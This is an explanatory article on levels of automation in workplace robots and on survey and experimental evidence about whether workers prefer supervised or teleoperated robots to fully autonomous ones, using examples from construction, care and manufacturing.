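# Why workers prefer supervised robots to fully autonomous ones, and what this means for levels of automation

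## What do supervised and fully autonomous mean for a robot at work?

Robots at work differ in how much of a task they do without a person, which engineers call the level of automation. On some building sites and in some mines, a person steers the machine from a distance. In many warehouses, the machine drives itself while someone monitors it on a screen, and a few machines run for hours with nobody watching. Many workers say they would rather work with or near a robot that a person operates or supervises than one that runs on its own. Exactly what they prefer depends on what "supervised" means and on whether they are the ones supervising.

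### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles remotely when searching for objects, recovering them and handling them. Some of those vehicles could do part of the work alone, so the two engineers needed a way to describe how a person and a computer might share a decision. They listed ten. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the list, and it is their version that most later writers use. In plain words:

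1. The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option, which the person may ignore.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
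8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The list measures several things in turn, so its levels are not even steps on a single scale. From levels 2 to 4, the computer's advice becomes more specific. From levels 7 to 9, the machine behaves identically, and only how much it tells the person changes.

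The step that matters most for a worker is probably the one from level 5 to level 6. If the person does nothing, the robot stays where it is at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so a supervisor's distraction, which is only a nuisance at level 5, becomes a hazard. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review of farm robots, uses the same wording for machines in the field: at level 6 the farmer has a short time to veto the robot's decision before the robot carries it out. A five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995 makes the same distinction. According to an aviation paper by MITRE, an American research organisation, one level of that scale requires the person to agree to the system's decision, while at the next level up the person can only veto it.

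### Four stages of one task

A single number also doesn't show which part of the task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. If a crane has a camera that only spots people, the first stage is highly automated and a person does the other three.

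*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) drew on a large survey of German workers about digital tools and production machines, some of which give instructions to their users. A substantial part of the automation was at the deciding stage, while people still did the physical work. For example, a warehouse picker whose headset names the next shelf does all the acting and little of the deciding. This is close to the reverse of supervising a robot, but an average of the four stages would make the two jobs look alike.

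Hospital robotics has the same problem. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review, proposes reporting four aspects of autonomy separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The ten levels barely cover the fourth, since they specify who makes decisions and who is told about them, but not who is accountable for the result.

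### From computers to robots

*Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2012 report by Beer, Fisk and Rogers that became a journal article in 2014, bases its scale on three verbs that roboticists already used: sense, plan and act. These verbs suit a robot because it moves through the world and pushes on it. The scale classifies whether the human, the robot or both do each of the three. Beer, Fisk and Rogers had in mind service robots for homes, hospitals and other workplaces.

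| Level | Name | Senses | Plans | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual teleoperation | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 | Action support | Both | Human | Both |
| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both |
| 4 | Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot |
| 5 | Decision support | Both | Both | Robot |
| 6 | Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot |
| 7 | Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot |
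| 8 | Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot |
| 9 | Executive control | Robot | Robot, sometimes from a human's goal | Robot |
| 10 | Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 divide the work between human and robot in the same way, but differ in who initiates the human's involvement. At level 5, the human chooses the plan and gives the command. At level 6, the human watches and steps in when the robot has difficulty. At level 7, the robot asks for help.

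The two scales share their end points and not much in between. Level 8 on the 2000 list is a machine that reports only when somebody asks. Level 8 on the robot scale is a machine that a human monitors continuously and can override. A survey that asked workers about "a level 8 robot" would get two different answers depending on which list its designers had read. (Numbers below refer to the 2000 list.)

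Beer and colleagues also insist that a level of autonomy applies to a particular task in a particular place, not to the robot itself. For example, a Roomba vacuum cleaner is autonomous on a flat floor, semi-autonomous if the task includes picking up toys and emptying the dust bin, and useless on stairs. Levels are even harder to assign on building sites, where the floor changes from week to week. *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (2026) describes a classification of human–robot work in construction that therefore needs sixteen categories, grouped under team, task and environment.

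Some researchers have tried to measure autonomy instead of labeling it. One method, which Beer and colleagues take from earlier work by Yanco and Drury, compares the share of time a robot works alone with the share in which a human has to control it. If an operator steers for two minutes of a ten-minute run, autonomy is 80% and intervention 20%. Another method times how long a human can neglect the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Beer and colleagues warn that both measures also depend on factors other than the robot's abilities, including how much the user trusts it. This is a problem for research on preferences, because a nervous operator who keeps taking control will make the robot look less autonomous than it is, and the study will then record low autonomy that reflects the operator's nervousness rather than the robot's abilities.

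*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) makes a broader objection, that most studies that define autonomy at all use only a one-dimensional scale of human involvement. It reviews the literature and separates six things that researchers call autonomy. Three concern what the robot and the human each do while the robot is running, one concerns how much humans settled beforehand, and two concern the autonomy a robot expresses, in mind or in body. Its example of people who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot bears directly on workers' preferences. Their hesitation looks like a dislike of losing control if autonomy means less control for the user, but like a fear of intelligent machines if it means a sophisticated mind. A stop button might help with the dislike of losing control and do nothing for the fear.

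### Teleoperated, supervised, in the loop, autonomous

A person controls a teleoperated robot's movements from a distance throughout the task. A supervised robot acts by itself while a person watches, sets limits and can stop or redirect it. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (Retzer and Niessen, 2026) used the ten levels and four stages as the background for interviews with 20 workers. It contrasts a fully teleoperated robot, which needs a person's attention for the entire task, with a delivery robot, which can take orders at intervals and work without oversight between them.

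"Human in the loop" strictly means that the machine needs a person's input or approval to continue, which covers levels 1 to 5, though popular use is broader. A robot that proceeds unless somebody objects has a supervisor but no human in the loop in this strict sense. European labour agreements use a similar phrase, "human in control", for the say that workers keep over their own work.

A fully autonomous robot chooses and carries out its actions with no person approving or watching. Many machines called autonomous don't meet this definition. Niehaus and colleagues point out that much automation follows pre-programmed rules and still needs an operator to do something before or after. They reserve "autonomous" for systems that need no human input or guidance. Even laboratory researchers can use such labels loosely. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes kitchen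 robots that people direct with eye movements and brain signals, at three settings. At the top setting, "full automation", the user still picks a food or drink before the robot does the rest.

That system also illustrates adjustable autonomy, in which the robot's level of autonomy can go up or down during use. Beer and colleagues distinguish versions in which only the user can change the level from versions in which the robot can change it too, for instance by handing control back when it is uncertain. Deciding what should trigger a switch is hard, and so is telling the user that one has happened. A user who misses the message may believe the robot is still steering.

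### Operator, supervisor and bystander

All of these definitions refer to "the human", as if there were only one. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, argued that people in different roles need different information from a robot, and distinguished several roles, including the operator, the supervisor and the bystander. The operator controls the robot's movements. The supervisor leaves the movements to the robot and oversees the job, perhaps with several robots at once. The bystander does neither, but shares the robot's space and may still affect it, for example by stepping into its path and making it stop.

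One person can hold all three roles in a day, but a study's results are harder to interpret when it changes the role and the robot together. In *Delegation or Collaboration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues interviewed 36 construction professionals about imagined robots. Some would take over a skilled trade task, such as installing a wall, and others would assist, for instance by delivering heavy materials. Each came in a remote-controlled and an autonomous version. In the remote-controlled version of the wall-installing robot, the human was an operator or a supervisor with continuous control. For the autonomous version, the researchers also asked people to respond as bystanders. The role and the robot often do change together on a real site, but someone who prefers the remote-controlled version may be expressing a view about robots, or may simply prefer holding the controls to standing next to a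 machine that nobody nearby is controlling.

### A robot carrying plasterboard

The table shows one plausible design at each of four levels of automation for a tracked robot that carries plasterboard from the hoist on one side of a building to the rooms where a crew is lining the walls.

| Level | Who picks the route? | Who can stop the robot? | Who learns what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator, by steering all the way | The operator, by letting go of the controls | The operator sees the camera picture and gets no advice |
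| 5 | The robot proposes a route and the supervisor approves it | The supervisor, by withholding approval or by sending a stop command later | The supervisor sees the route before the robot moves |
| 8 | The robot | The supervisor, if he or she happens to be watching | The supervisor learns the route only by asking |
| 10 | The robot | Nobody through the normal controls; anyone within reach of an emergency stop button, if there is one | Nobody |

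The middle column needs careful reading because the ten levels specify who decides and who is told, not who can stop the machine. Two robots at level 8 could therefore differ greatly in who can stop them. Level 8 is also where supervision depends most on the supervisor. The robot behaves the same way whether its supervisor keeps asking for the route, and so has nearly as much information as at level 7, or is on the telephone and has none.

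At level 1, with the operator in the site office, an electrician on a stepladder in the corridor sees a loaded machine coming round the corner with nobody near it. The electrician would see the same thing at level 10. If the operator instead walks behind the robot with a handset, the electrician sees a person with the machine, though the level is still 1. A bystander therefore judges autonomy largely by whether a person is visible, and can't tell the level of automation unless somebody has explained it or the robot signals it. Beer and colleagues list this mismatch between perceived and actual autonomy among the gaps in the field, because little was known about how it affects people's performance.

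A robot's level of automation can also differ between stages of the same job. Suppose the supervisor approves each route, which puts deciding at level 5. The robot may still scan the corridors, work out whether a stack of pallets leaves enough room, and drive itself without help, which puts gathering information, analysis and most of the acting near the top of the scale. When it arrives, two workers lift the sheets off by hand, at level 1. A manager could reasonably call this robot autonomous, and the two workers could reasonably disagree because they still have to unload it.

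### Trust and perceived safety

Studies of how workers respond to such machines mostly measure trust and perceived safety. Trust is the willingness to rely on a machine when its failure could do harm. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the machine, which is distinct from the measured risk of injury. A person can have one without the other. A supervisor in an office may trust the plasterboard robot with an expensive load but have no feelings about personal safety, because the robot is nowhere near. The electrician may feel safe behind a barrier and still think the robot is badly made.

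Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust and perceived safety. In a widely used trust scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements from "not at all" to "extremely". Some statements are favourable (the system is reliable) and others are unfavourable (the system is deceptive). For perceived safety, many robot studies use a short part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate their own state between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". These ratings measure mood, and somebody can be relaxed beside a dangerous machine, especially after working beside it for years without an accident.

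Behaviour gives a second kind of evidence. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined use as people voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse as relying on it too much, which can lead them to stop monitoring it properly. Trust influences use, but so do workload and risk, and individuals differ widely. An experiment that Beer and colleagues describe shows how hard it is to separate these influences. Circles flashed on a screen and vanished, an automated aid estimated how many there had been, and participants either accepted the estimate or recounted for themselves. Both younger and older adults relied on the aid less as the consequences of mistakes became more serious. They may have done so because they had more to lose, even if their opinion of the aid had not changed.

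Measures of use suit operators and supervisors, who can switch the robot off. For bystanders, who can't, researchers look at how much distance people keep, whether they slow down or take a detour, and how often they glance at the robot. These are natural signs of perceived safety, though people may also keep their distance out of politeness or because of a site rule.

Body signals are the third kind of measurement. Skin sensors detect small changes in sweating, chest straps and wristbands record heart rate, and eye trackers show where a person is looking. Workers do not have to stop to fill in a form, and the signals can catch a moment of alarm that a worker would not mention afterwards. But the signals reflect arousal from any cause, so a plasterer who has just carried boards up two flights of stairs will have a fast pulse and damp skin whether or not a robot is in the room. This is one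 reason they are easier to interpret in a laboratory than on a building site.

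## Do workers prefer supervised robots, and by how much?

On average, people prefer robots that a person at least partly controls, but the preference is small. In the largest direct comparison, it was about a quarter of the usual spread between people's answers. Few of the people in these studies are known to have worked beside a robot. Researchers mostly questioned people online or invited volunteers to try a simulation. Companies that sell safety software or machinery paid for most of the polls of actual workers.

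### Three descriptions of a robot

In April 2019, researchers at Tampere University in Finland ran the largest comparison, which they published in 2021. They recruited 969 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person was randomly assigned to read about fully teleoperated robots, which a human operates, semi-autonomous robots, which partly share control with a human, or fully autonomous robots, which act without human intervention. The descriptions were only a few words long, and they had no pictures because a robot's looks affect what people think it can do. Respondents then rated how comfortable they would be using such a robot as equipment at work, from 1 (totally uncomfortable) to 7 (totally comfortable).

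| Description | Average comfort | Standard deviation | Advantage over fully autonomous (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully teleoperated | 5.35 | 1.37 | 0.24 |
| Semi-autonomous | 5.29 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| Fully autonomous | 4.99 | 1.57 | – |

Cohen's d, in the last column, divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual answers. The gap between teleoperated and fully autonomous robots is 5.35 − 4.99 = 0.36 points. If the groups were about equally large, their combined standard deviation is √((1.37² + 1.57²) / 2), or 1.47, and d is 0.36 / 1.47, or 0.24. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the teleoperated group will be more comfortable than a randomly chosen person from the autonomous group about 57 times in 100. If the description made no difference, it would be 50 times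 in 100.

The effect is small but probably not due to chance. If the descriptions made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time.

Respondents were about as comfortable with semi-autonomous robots as with teleoperated ones, and the gap of 0.06 points could easily be chance. They didn't seem to mind a robot doing part of the work by itself, but they mildly disliked one that no human had any control over. The average for fully autonomous robots was still a full point above the middle of the scale, so most of these people were less comfortable with them rather than uncomfortable.

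None of the three descriptions quite fits a supervised robot. A robot that "partly shares control" might help an operator steer, or it might work alone and ask for help when it gets stuck. The experiment therefore supports a preference for some human control, but it is weaker evidence of a preference for the kind of control a supervisor has.

The same people also rated how comfortable they would be with the robot as a coworker, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers suggest that the word "coworker" already implies some autonomy, so the description added little. The respondent's role may also matter, though this is speculative. Someone who uses a robot as equipment operates or supervises it, but someone working alongside it may only be a bystander, who gains no control when somebody else holds the handset. The lack of a significant difference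 also doesn't show that the groups felt the same.

In an earlier survey, in January 2019, the same team asked 1,003 other Americans the same two questions without mentioning autonomy. Comfort averaged 5.23 for a robot as equipment and 4.32 for a robot as a coworker. That gap of 0.91 points is two and a half times the gap between teleoperated and fully autonomous robots, which suggests that what a manager calls the machine could matter more to people than how much of the task it does alone. Comfort also differed a lot from person to person. Respondents who were one standard deviation more confident about learning new technology were 0.38 standard deviations more comfortable with robot equipment, after controlling for age, education, personality and experience with robots.

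### Videos of a humanoid and virtual bricks

A few researchers have gone beyond written descriptions. In *Autonomous vs. tele-operated*, Weiss, Wurhofer and colleagues (2008) showed two focus groups videos of HRP-2, a Japanese humanoid robot, to find out whether people see it differently when it works autonomously than when a person controls it remotely. Participants were positive about the remotely controlled robot. They were also open to a humanoid as a working partner, provided its tasks and working procedures stayed clearly distinct from a human's.

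Later researchers have stated this result more strongly. The Tampere team, for example, described it as an indication that people feel safer with teleoperated robots and prefer working with them. Two focus groups can't support much more than an indication, because participants hear one another's answers and one confident speaker can shift the whole group. The evidence is therefore closer to two observations than to one per participant.

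In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Construction Robotics* (Shayesteh and Jebelli, 2022), participants laid bricks with robots in immersive virtual reality, both with and without a human in the loop. They rated their trust on the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, a questionnaire on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully. Trust was significantly higher with a human in the loop.

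This design has advantages over the online experiment. Shayesteh and Jebelli compared each person's trust under one arrangement with the same person's trust under the other, so large differences between individuals could not hide the effect. The participants also worked with a robot, even if the bricks weighed nothing and the robot could not hurt them. But a significant result shows only that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was larger than the one in the online experiment.

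### Supervision, or taking part?

In the bricklaying task, the human in the loop also rated the robot. A participant whose input the robot needs knows more about what it will do next, has some influence over the result, and is busier. Any of these could raise trust even if supervision itself had no effect.

How workers assign blame could also explain the result. *Attributing responsibility for performance failure on worker-robot trust in construction collaborative tasks* reports another simulated bricklaying task, in which workers' trust in the robot depended on whether they held themselves or the robot responsible for a failure. A worker who had a say in each step has more reason to accept part of the blame for a crooked wall, and so might think better of the robot than a worker who only watched it.

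To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a robot that the participant supervises with one that somebody else supervises and one that nobody does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, made a similar comparison for household robots. They recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women, and showed them a video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The participants then imagined four versions of it and rated their sense of agency with each, meaning how far they would feel in control of what they did and what came of it. From the ratings, Yang and colleagues built a statistical model, which gives these values on a five-point scale:

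| Who controls the robot? | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
| It is fully autonomous, with the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional whom the user doesn't know steers it remotely | 1.4 |

The professional's robot, teleoperated at level 1 of the ten levels, gave people no more feeling of control than the fully autonomous one. The robot that users had taught themselves did much better, even though it acted autonomously. In this study, having a part in directing the robot mattered most, and a human at the controls did not help if that person was a stranger. For a user who trusted the operator, the model's prediction for the professional's robot rises to 2.6. On a building site the operator is often a colleague, so the disadvantage might be smaller there.

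Sense of agency is not the same as preference, but participants also ranked the four robots for particular jobs. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would steer themselves first. The fully autonomous robot came last, behind even the one controlled by a stranger. For watering plants and collecting the mail, they mostly preferred the two robots that act by themselves, and more than a third raised worries about security or about trusting an outsider. People may therefore want a person in charge when a mistake could do serious harm, even if that person is someone else. The 21 participants were young and mostly female, and they were considering household chores, so this is only weak evidence of how a plasterer would feel.

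Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025), people felt more affinity with an autonomous household robot than with a remote-controlled one. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) cites evidence that people prefer autonomous, collaborative teamwork with robots to supervised teamwork.

### What workers tell pollsters

Evidence from workers themselves comes mainly from opinion polls, usually about "AI and automation" in general. In spring 2025 the research firm Obsurvant surveyed 1,003 UK workers in construction, hospitality, logistics, manufacturing and retail whose jobs require them to be physically present. SafetyCulture, which sells workplace software, paid for the survey. According to Builders Merchants News (2025), 78% of the construction workers trusted AI and automation to keep them safe at work. Yet 38% worried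 about machines making decisions without human oversight, and 58% trusted AI to provide insights or instructions but not to make decisions.

These answers are compatible because "AI and automation" covers both a camera that warns of a reversing lorry and a driverless excavator, and a worker can welcome the camera but dislike the excavator. The 58% would apparently accept something like level 4 of the ten levels, where the computer suggests and the person decides. This result is clearer than any in the online experiment, though it concerns AI's advice rather than a robot's movements.

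Workers in the other sectors answered in much the same way. FMJ's *Frontline workers trust AI and automation to keep them safe* (2025) reported that 76% of workers across all five sectors trusted the technology to keep them safe. Automation Magazine's *New findings released for this week's World Day for Safety and Health* reported that 40% worried about decisions made without oversight and 57% trusted AI to advise but not decide. If each sector supplied a fifth of the sample, about 200 construction workers took part, and their 38% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. These results give no sign that construction workers want more human oversight than shop and hotel workers. That may be because many respondents were thinking of software that draws up rotas or checks their work, rather than robots.

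The headline figure of 76% needs some caution because it is inconsistent with a regional release from SafetyCulture. Sync NI's *Northern Irish frontline workers are UK's most trusting of AI and automation* reports that the share who trust new technologies to keep them safe is 75% in Northern Ireland, 33% in Scotland, 30% in Wales and 28% on average across England. No average of these four figures can reach 76%, so the two releases must be based on different questions, different ways of counting the answers or different samples.

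In another British poll, only 44% of workers were confident that AI could cut risk and improve safety, Construction Management reported. Research Without Barriers ran the poll in August 2025 for Rapid Global, a safety technology firm, and questioned 504 workplace safety managers and 503 workers, according to HSM's *AI opportunity UK workers unconvinced*. Two companies in a similar business therefore got 76% and 44% from British workers within a few months, on questions that sound alike. The mix of industries differed somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording and the answer options. Either percentage alone would be a poor guide to what a particular crew thinks.

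In early 2019 Volvo Construction Equipment, which makes excavators and haulers, surveyed 2,219 people in the United States and the UK with the research firm Censuswide. By Volvo CE's own count, 205 of them were construction workers. Construction Dive reported that 46% of those workers were concerned about the safety risks of AI and robotics, 31% feared that the machines would replace them, and 17% worried about not knowing whom to blame when something goes wrong. Only 30% expected safety to improve. That 30% can't be compared directly with the 78% from 2025 to show that construction workers have become more favourable to automation, because expecting sites to become safer is different from trusting a technology, and the two samples come from different countries. The worry about blame is the closest of these answers to a wish for supervision, since a supervisor can be held responsible, but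 it was much less common than concern about safety.

Few pollsters have asked directly whether people want machines to depend on humans. United Robotics, a robot company, asked this in a survey of 8,000 people in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Italy for the news outlet Euronews Next. EEDesignIt's *Robot Acceptance Around the World* reports that 79% preferred machines that depend on humans to function. The respondents were members of the public rather than workers specifically, and several other questions were about humanlike androids, which may have made people more wary.

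The 79% and the effect size of 0.24 are compatible because a preference can be both widespread and weak. Someone who likes supervised robots only slightly better counts in full towards the 79% but hardly moves an average on a seven-point scale. A manager who sees only the poll could easily conclude that most workers strongly object to autonomous robots, when many may only mildly prefer supervised ones.

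Hexagon, a measurement and automation company, paid for the largest recent opinion study, whose second wave of fieldwork took place in October and November 2025. Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules* reported that 63% of adults would be comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, and 68% would rather have a robot than a human do heavy lifting. Among UK adults, the figures were 53% and 56% respectively, according to CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving*. The 86% who want clear rules are asking for regulation, which a fully autonomous robot could also satisfy. The study also found that 52% of adults would rather have a robot than a human monitor hazards. Monitoring hazards is part of a safety supervisor's job, so the wish for human control evidently doesn't extend to all monitoring.

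University researchers have also found workers fairly positive. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Cuellar, Forsey-Smerek and Shah, 2024) drew on a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and described them as more optimistic about new technology than they are usually portrayed, including about its effects on their safety and comfort. *Investigating Stakeholder Perception and Developing a Decision Framework for Robot Adoption* (2024), funded by a US Department of Transportation grant, surveyed people across the construction industry and also found positive attitudes, especially towards drones and layout robots, which mark out plans on the floor. Neither machine normally lifts anything heavy over a worker's head, so approval of them may not carry over to a robot that does.

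### Imagined robots and absent workers

Most people who answer such questions have to imagine the robot. In the online experiment, 61% of respondents had never used one. Autonomous heavy machines are rare even in construction. BuiltWorlds' industry survey *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) found that about 3% of respondents regularly deployed autonomous machinery, while 29% had only researched it. Someone who has never seen a driverless loader may imagine one that never makes mistakes, or one like a robot in a film.

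The direction of this bias is unclear. Unfamiliarity may make people more anxious. TechIntelPro's *Hexagon Study Reveals Global Divide in Attitudes Toward Robotics* (2026) reports that worry is highest where people have the least everyday contact with robots, with 52% of UK adults worried compared with 29% of South Koreans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and people who have had a near miss with a robot may well become more cautious than people who have only read about robots.

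People also answer differently when a question is about themselves. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov in which Americans expected robots to start taking people's jobs within five years, but not their own. Similarly, a person's general wish for human oversight may not match how they feel about robots in their own work. The same person might be quite relaxed about the robot that brings the plasterboard, or much more worried about it.

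Online samples raise a different problem because they leave out some workers. People on Mechanical Turk are used to computers and choose their own tasks, and the Tampere team did not recruit them through workplaces. SafetyCulture's respondents had hands-on jobs, but all were in full-time employment, so the survey probably missed many of the self-employed tradespeople and short-term labourers on UK building sites. These workers move between sites and have less chance to get to know a robot or its supervisor. An online questionnaire in English is also likely to miss workers who don't read English comfortably.

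Random assignment protects the comparison within the online experiment from some of these problems. The three groups were alike, so the difference of 0.36 points is a fair estimate of how the descriptions affected those 969 people. The difference could be larger among crane operators, because they have more to lose if a machine goes wrong, or smaller, because they already work around machines that other people control.

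Managers' answers are a poor substitute for those of crews, though managers are easier to reach. In the Rapid Global survey, 75% of managers and 44% of workers were confident that AI could cut risk, and 51% of managers and 20% of workers thought their business was ready to adopt it. Those gaps are far too large to be chance. Managers' views still help to predict which robots a firm will buy, but a contractor who relied on them to judge how a crew will react to an autonomous robot would probably underestimate the resistance.

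Participants in these surveys and experiments also didn't have to accept slower deliveries, a smaller crew or a lower bonus in exchange for having someone watch the robot, so even a very slight preference could show up in their answers. Researchers could instead ask the crew lining the walls whether they would wait ten more minutes for each load of plasterboard so that someone could approve the robot's route. Some would surely say yes, and the share who did would measure the preference better than another average on a seven-point scale.

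## Which decisions do workers want a person to keep?

A crew might want a person to approve a plasterboard robot's route but be happy for the robot to drive it. Most surveys don't separate decisions, such as approving the route, from actions, such as driving it, so their results can't show which one bothers workers. The few studies that do separate them suggest that workers object more to a machine deciding than to a machine acting, but this evidence is limited because the two most relevant studies involved only 45 workers in total.

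### Twenty interviews

Retzer and Niessen interviewed 20 German workers between August and November 2024. Five worked in hospitality, five at an engineering firm that builds prototypes, and ten in care facilities. None had relevant experience with robots. The engineering firm owned a welding robot, but none of the five regularly worked with it, and one care facility had tried a mobile robot arm but never put it into use. The interviewers asked first about people's daily tasks, then about jobs a robot might do and the steps involved, and finally about how independent the robot should be. That probably produced more considered answers than a one-line survey question would have, even though the robots were imaginary.

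Retzer and Niessen then compared the answers with the ten levels of automation, stage by stage. People's wishes ranged across the whole scale for gathering information, analysing it and deciding. One care worker wanted the robot to do nothing without an order: "I give orders, he has to respond, he has to report back." Another wanted a robot that thinks for itself but obeys when told, around level 5. A manufacturing worker said, "The more autonomous, the better."

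Workers agreed more closely on how much autonomy a robot should have when carrying out a task that somebody has already decided on. Workers in manufacturing and care tended to see a trade-off between safety and efficiency, and they settled on about level 8, where the machine acts and tells the person only if asked. Even the strictest of them allowed the robot some freedom at this stage. Care workers wanted robots to have the least autonomy overall, and they largely agreed that robots should stay out of medical and nursing care in the strict sense. Hospitality workers said less about autonomy and took no extreme positions. They talked more about working with the robot while a human kept authority.

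This agreement on action is looser than it looks from a single number. Retzer and Niessen chose the levels themselves, based on what people said, and they don't report how many people held each view. They also found it useful to present autonomy to workers as a compromise between control with interruptions and an uninterrupted workflow, and they recommend doing so. If the interviewers described it that way, a middle position was an easy answer for workers to give.

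### What level 8 means once somebody has decided

A person can still be in charge when a robot works at level 8 for action alone. If the whole job were at level 8, the robot would also choose what to do. Suppose a care worker tells a robot to take the laundry to the third floor. The worker has decided what should move, where and when. The robot then collects the laundry, takes the lift and unloads, and the worker hears about it only by asking. Deciding is at level 1 and acting is at level 8. The worker is in charge in much the same way as a site manager who tells an electrician which room to wire and doesn't stay to watch.

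The ten levels suit decisions much better than actions. Once the worker has given the order, nothing remains to propose, approve or veto, so levels 2 to 6 don't apply unless the robot asks again before each movement. That leaves level 1, where the person does the work by hand, and levels 7 to 10, which differ mainly in how much the machine tells people. "Level 8 for action" therefore means little more than that the robot should carry out the order without repeatedly interrupting the worker.

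By this reading, the care worker who wanted a report after every order was asking for level 7. Care workers also wanted a reliable record of everything the robot had done during a shift. Level 8 depends on a record like this, because workers at that level can ask the robot what it did.

The scale also omits the limits on a robot's actions, which may matter more to workers than the reporting. One manufacturing worker would let the robot take the initiative and look for its own solutions while it ran a program, but said that "everything has to stay within the box".

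This worker was giving up some decisions. A robot carrying laundry has to choose whether to squeeze past a wheelchair or wait, and that choice is hard to separate from the driving. How much a person gives up by accepting level 8 for action depends on how detailed the order is. "Take the laundry upstairs" leaves the robot to decide much more than an order with a fixed route and a speed limit. The interviews are therefore better evidence that workers want to set the goal and the limits than that they want to make every decision, and setting limits is already part of a supervisor's job.

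### Choosing who does what

Factory employees showed a similar preference when they worked with a real robot. Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, recruited 25 employees of an Austrian electronics manufacturer, most of them from production, to assemble a device with a robot arm. The job had 18 steps, and either the person or the robot could do 13 of them. In one round, the employees divided up those 13 steps themselves on a screen. In the other, the researchers had assigned most of the job to the robot, leaving the person only four steps.

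Eighteen of the 25 participants preferred to divide the work themselves, and they felt more in control and more competent when they did so. The six steps they most often kept were all checks, such as comparing a circuit board with the order list. Of the six they most often gave to the robot, three involved handling parts, and the others were a joining step, a check and an update to the order list.

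This looks like a preference for letting the machine act while a person judges the result, but some employees may have kept the checks only because they doubted that the robot could do them. An arm with a gripper looks as if it is made for picking things up. Although the researchers had told the employees that the robot could do all the shared steps, the employees mostly explained their choices by who was more competent. Those who doubted the robot might give up the checks after seeing it do them successfully.

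Control also had drawbacks. When the employees divided the work themselves, they rated the collaboration lower, found the job more physically demanding and made more mistakes than when the researchers had divided it in advance.

Some earlier experiments suggested the opposite. In one by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were more satisfied when the robot assigned the tasks. Those participants came from a university, and Schmidbauer and colleagues suggest that such people can only imagine an assembly job, while their own participants cared about how their workplace would change. This explanation is plausible, but their study is too limited to settle the question, since its 25 participants all came from one company and were using this kind of robot for the first time.

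### Choosing when to help

A robot that assists a worker also needs some way to detect when to step in. Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues (2024) report in *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* that workers viewed robots that helped as needed more favourably than robots that always intervened or stood back, particularly on autonomy and job security. The finding comes from a five-page conference paper by Kaur, Banerjee and Banerjee (2023), *Studying Worker Perceptions on Safety, Autonomy, and Job Security in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Pietrantoni and colleagues don't say how many workers took part or how large the difference was.

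A robot that helps "as needed" may decide for itself when to help, whereas with help "on request" the worker decides. *Analysis of Lifting Activity to Facilitate Creation of AI Approaches*, a project poster by one of the paper's authors (Banerjee, 2022), describes the aim as a robot that detects from data when a worker needs help with a lift. It also describes a survey of 424 workers in the United States, Canada, the UK and Australia about such robots, which may be the survey behind the paper. If so, the workers may have preferred a robot that judges for itself when to help and otherwise leaves them alone.

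That judgment is difficult to automate. For the same project, 24 people lifted packages weighing up to 45 pounds, and software classified the lifts as heavy or light and as hard or easy, with 71% to 81% accuracy. A robot with that accuracy would misjudge roughly one lift in four and sometimes leave a struggling worker without help.

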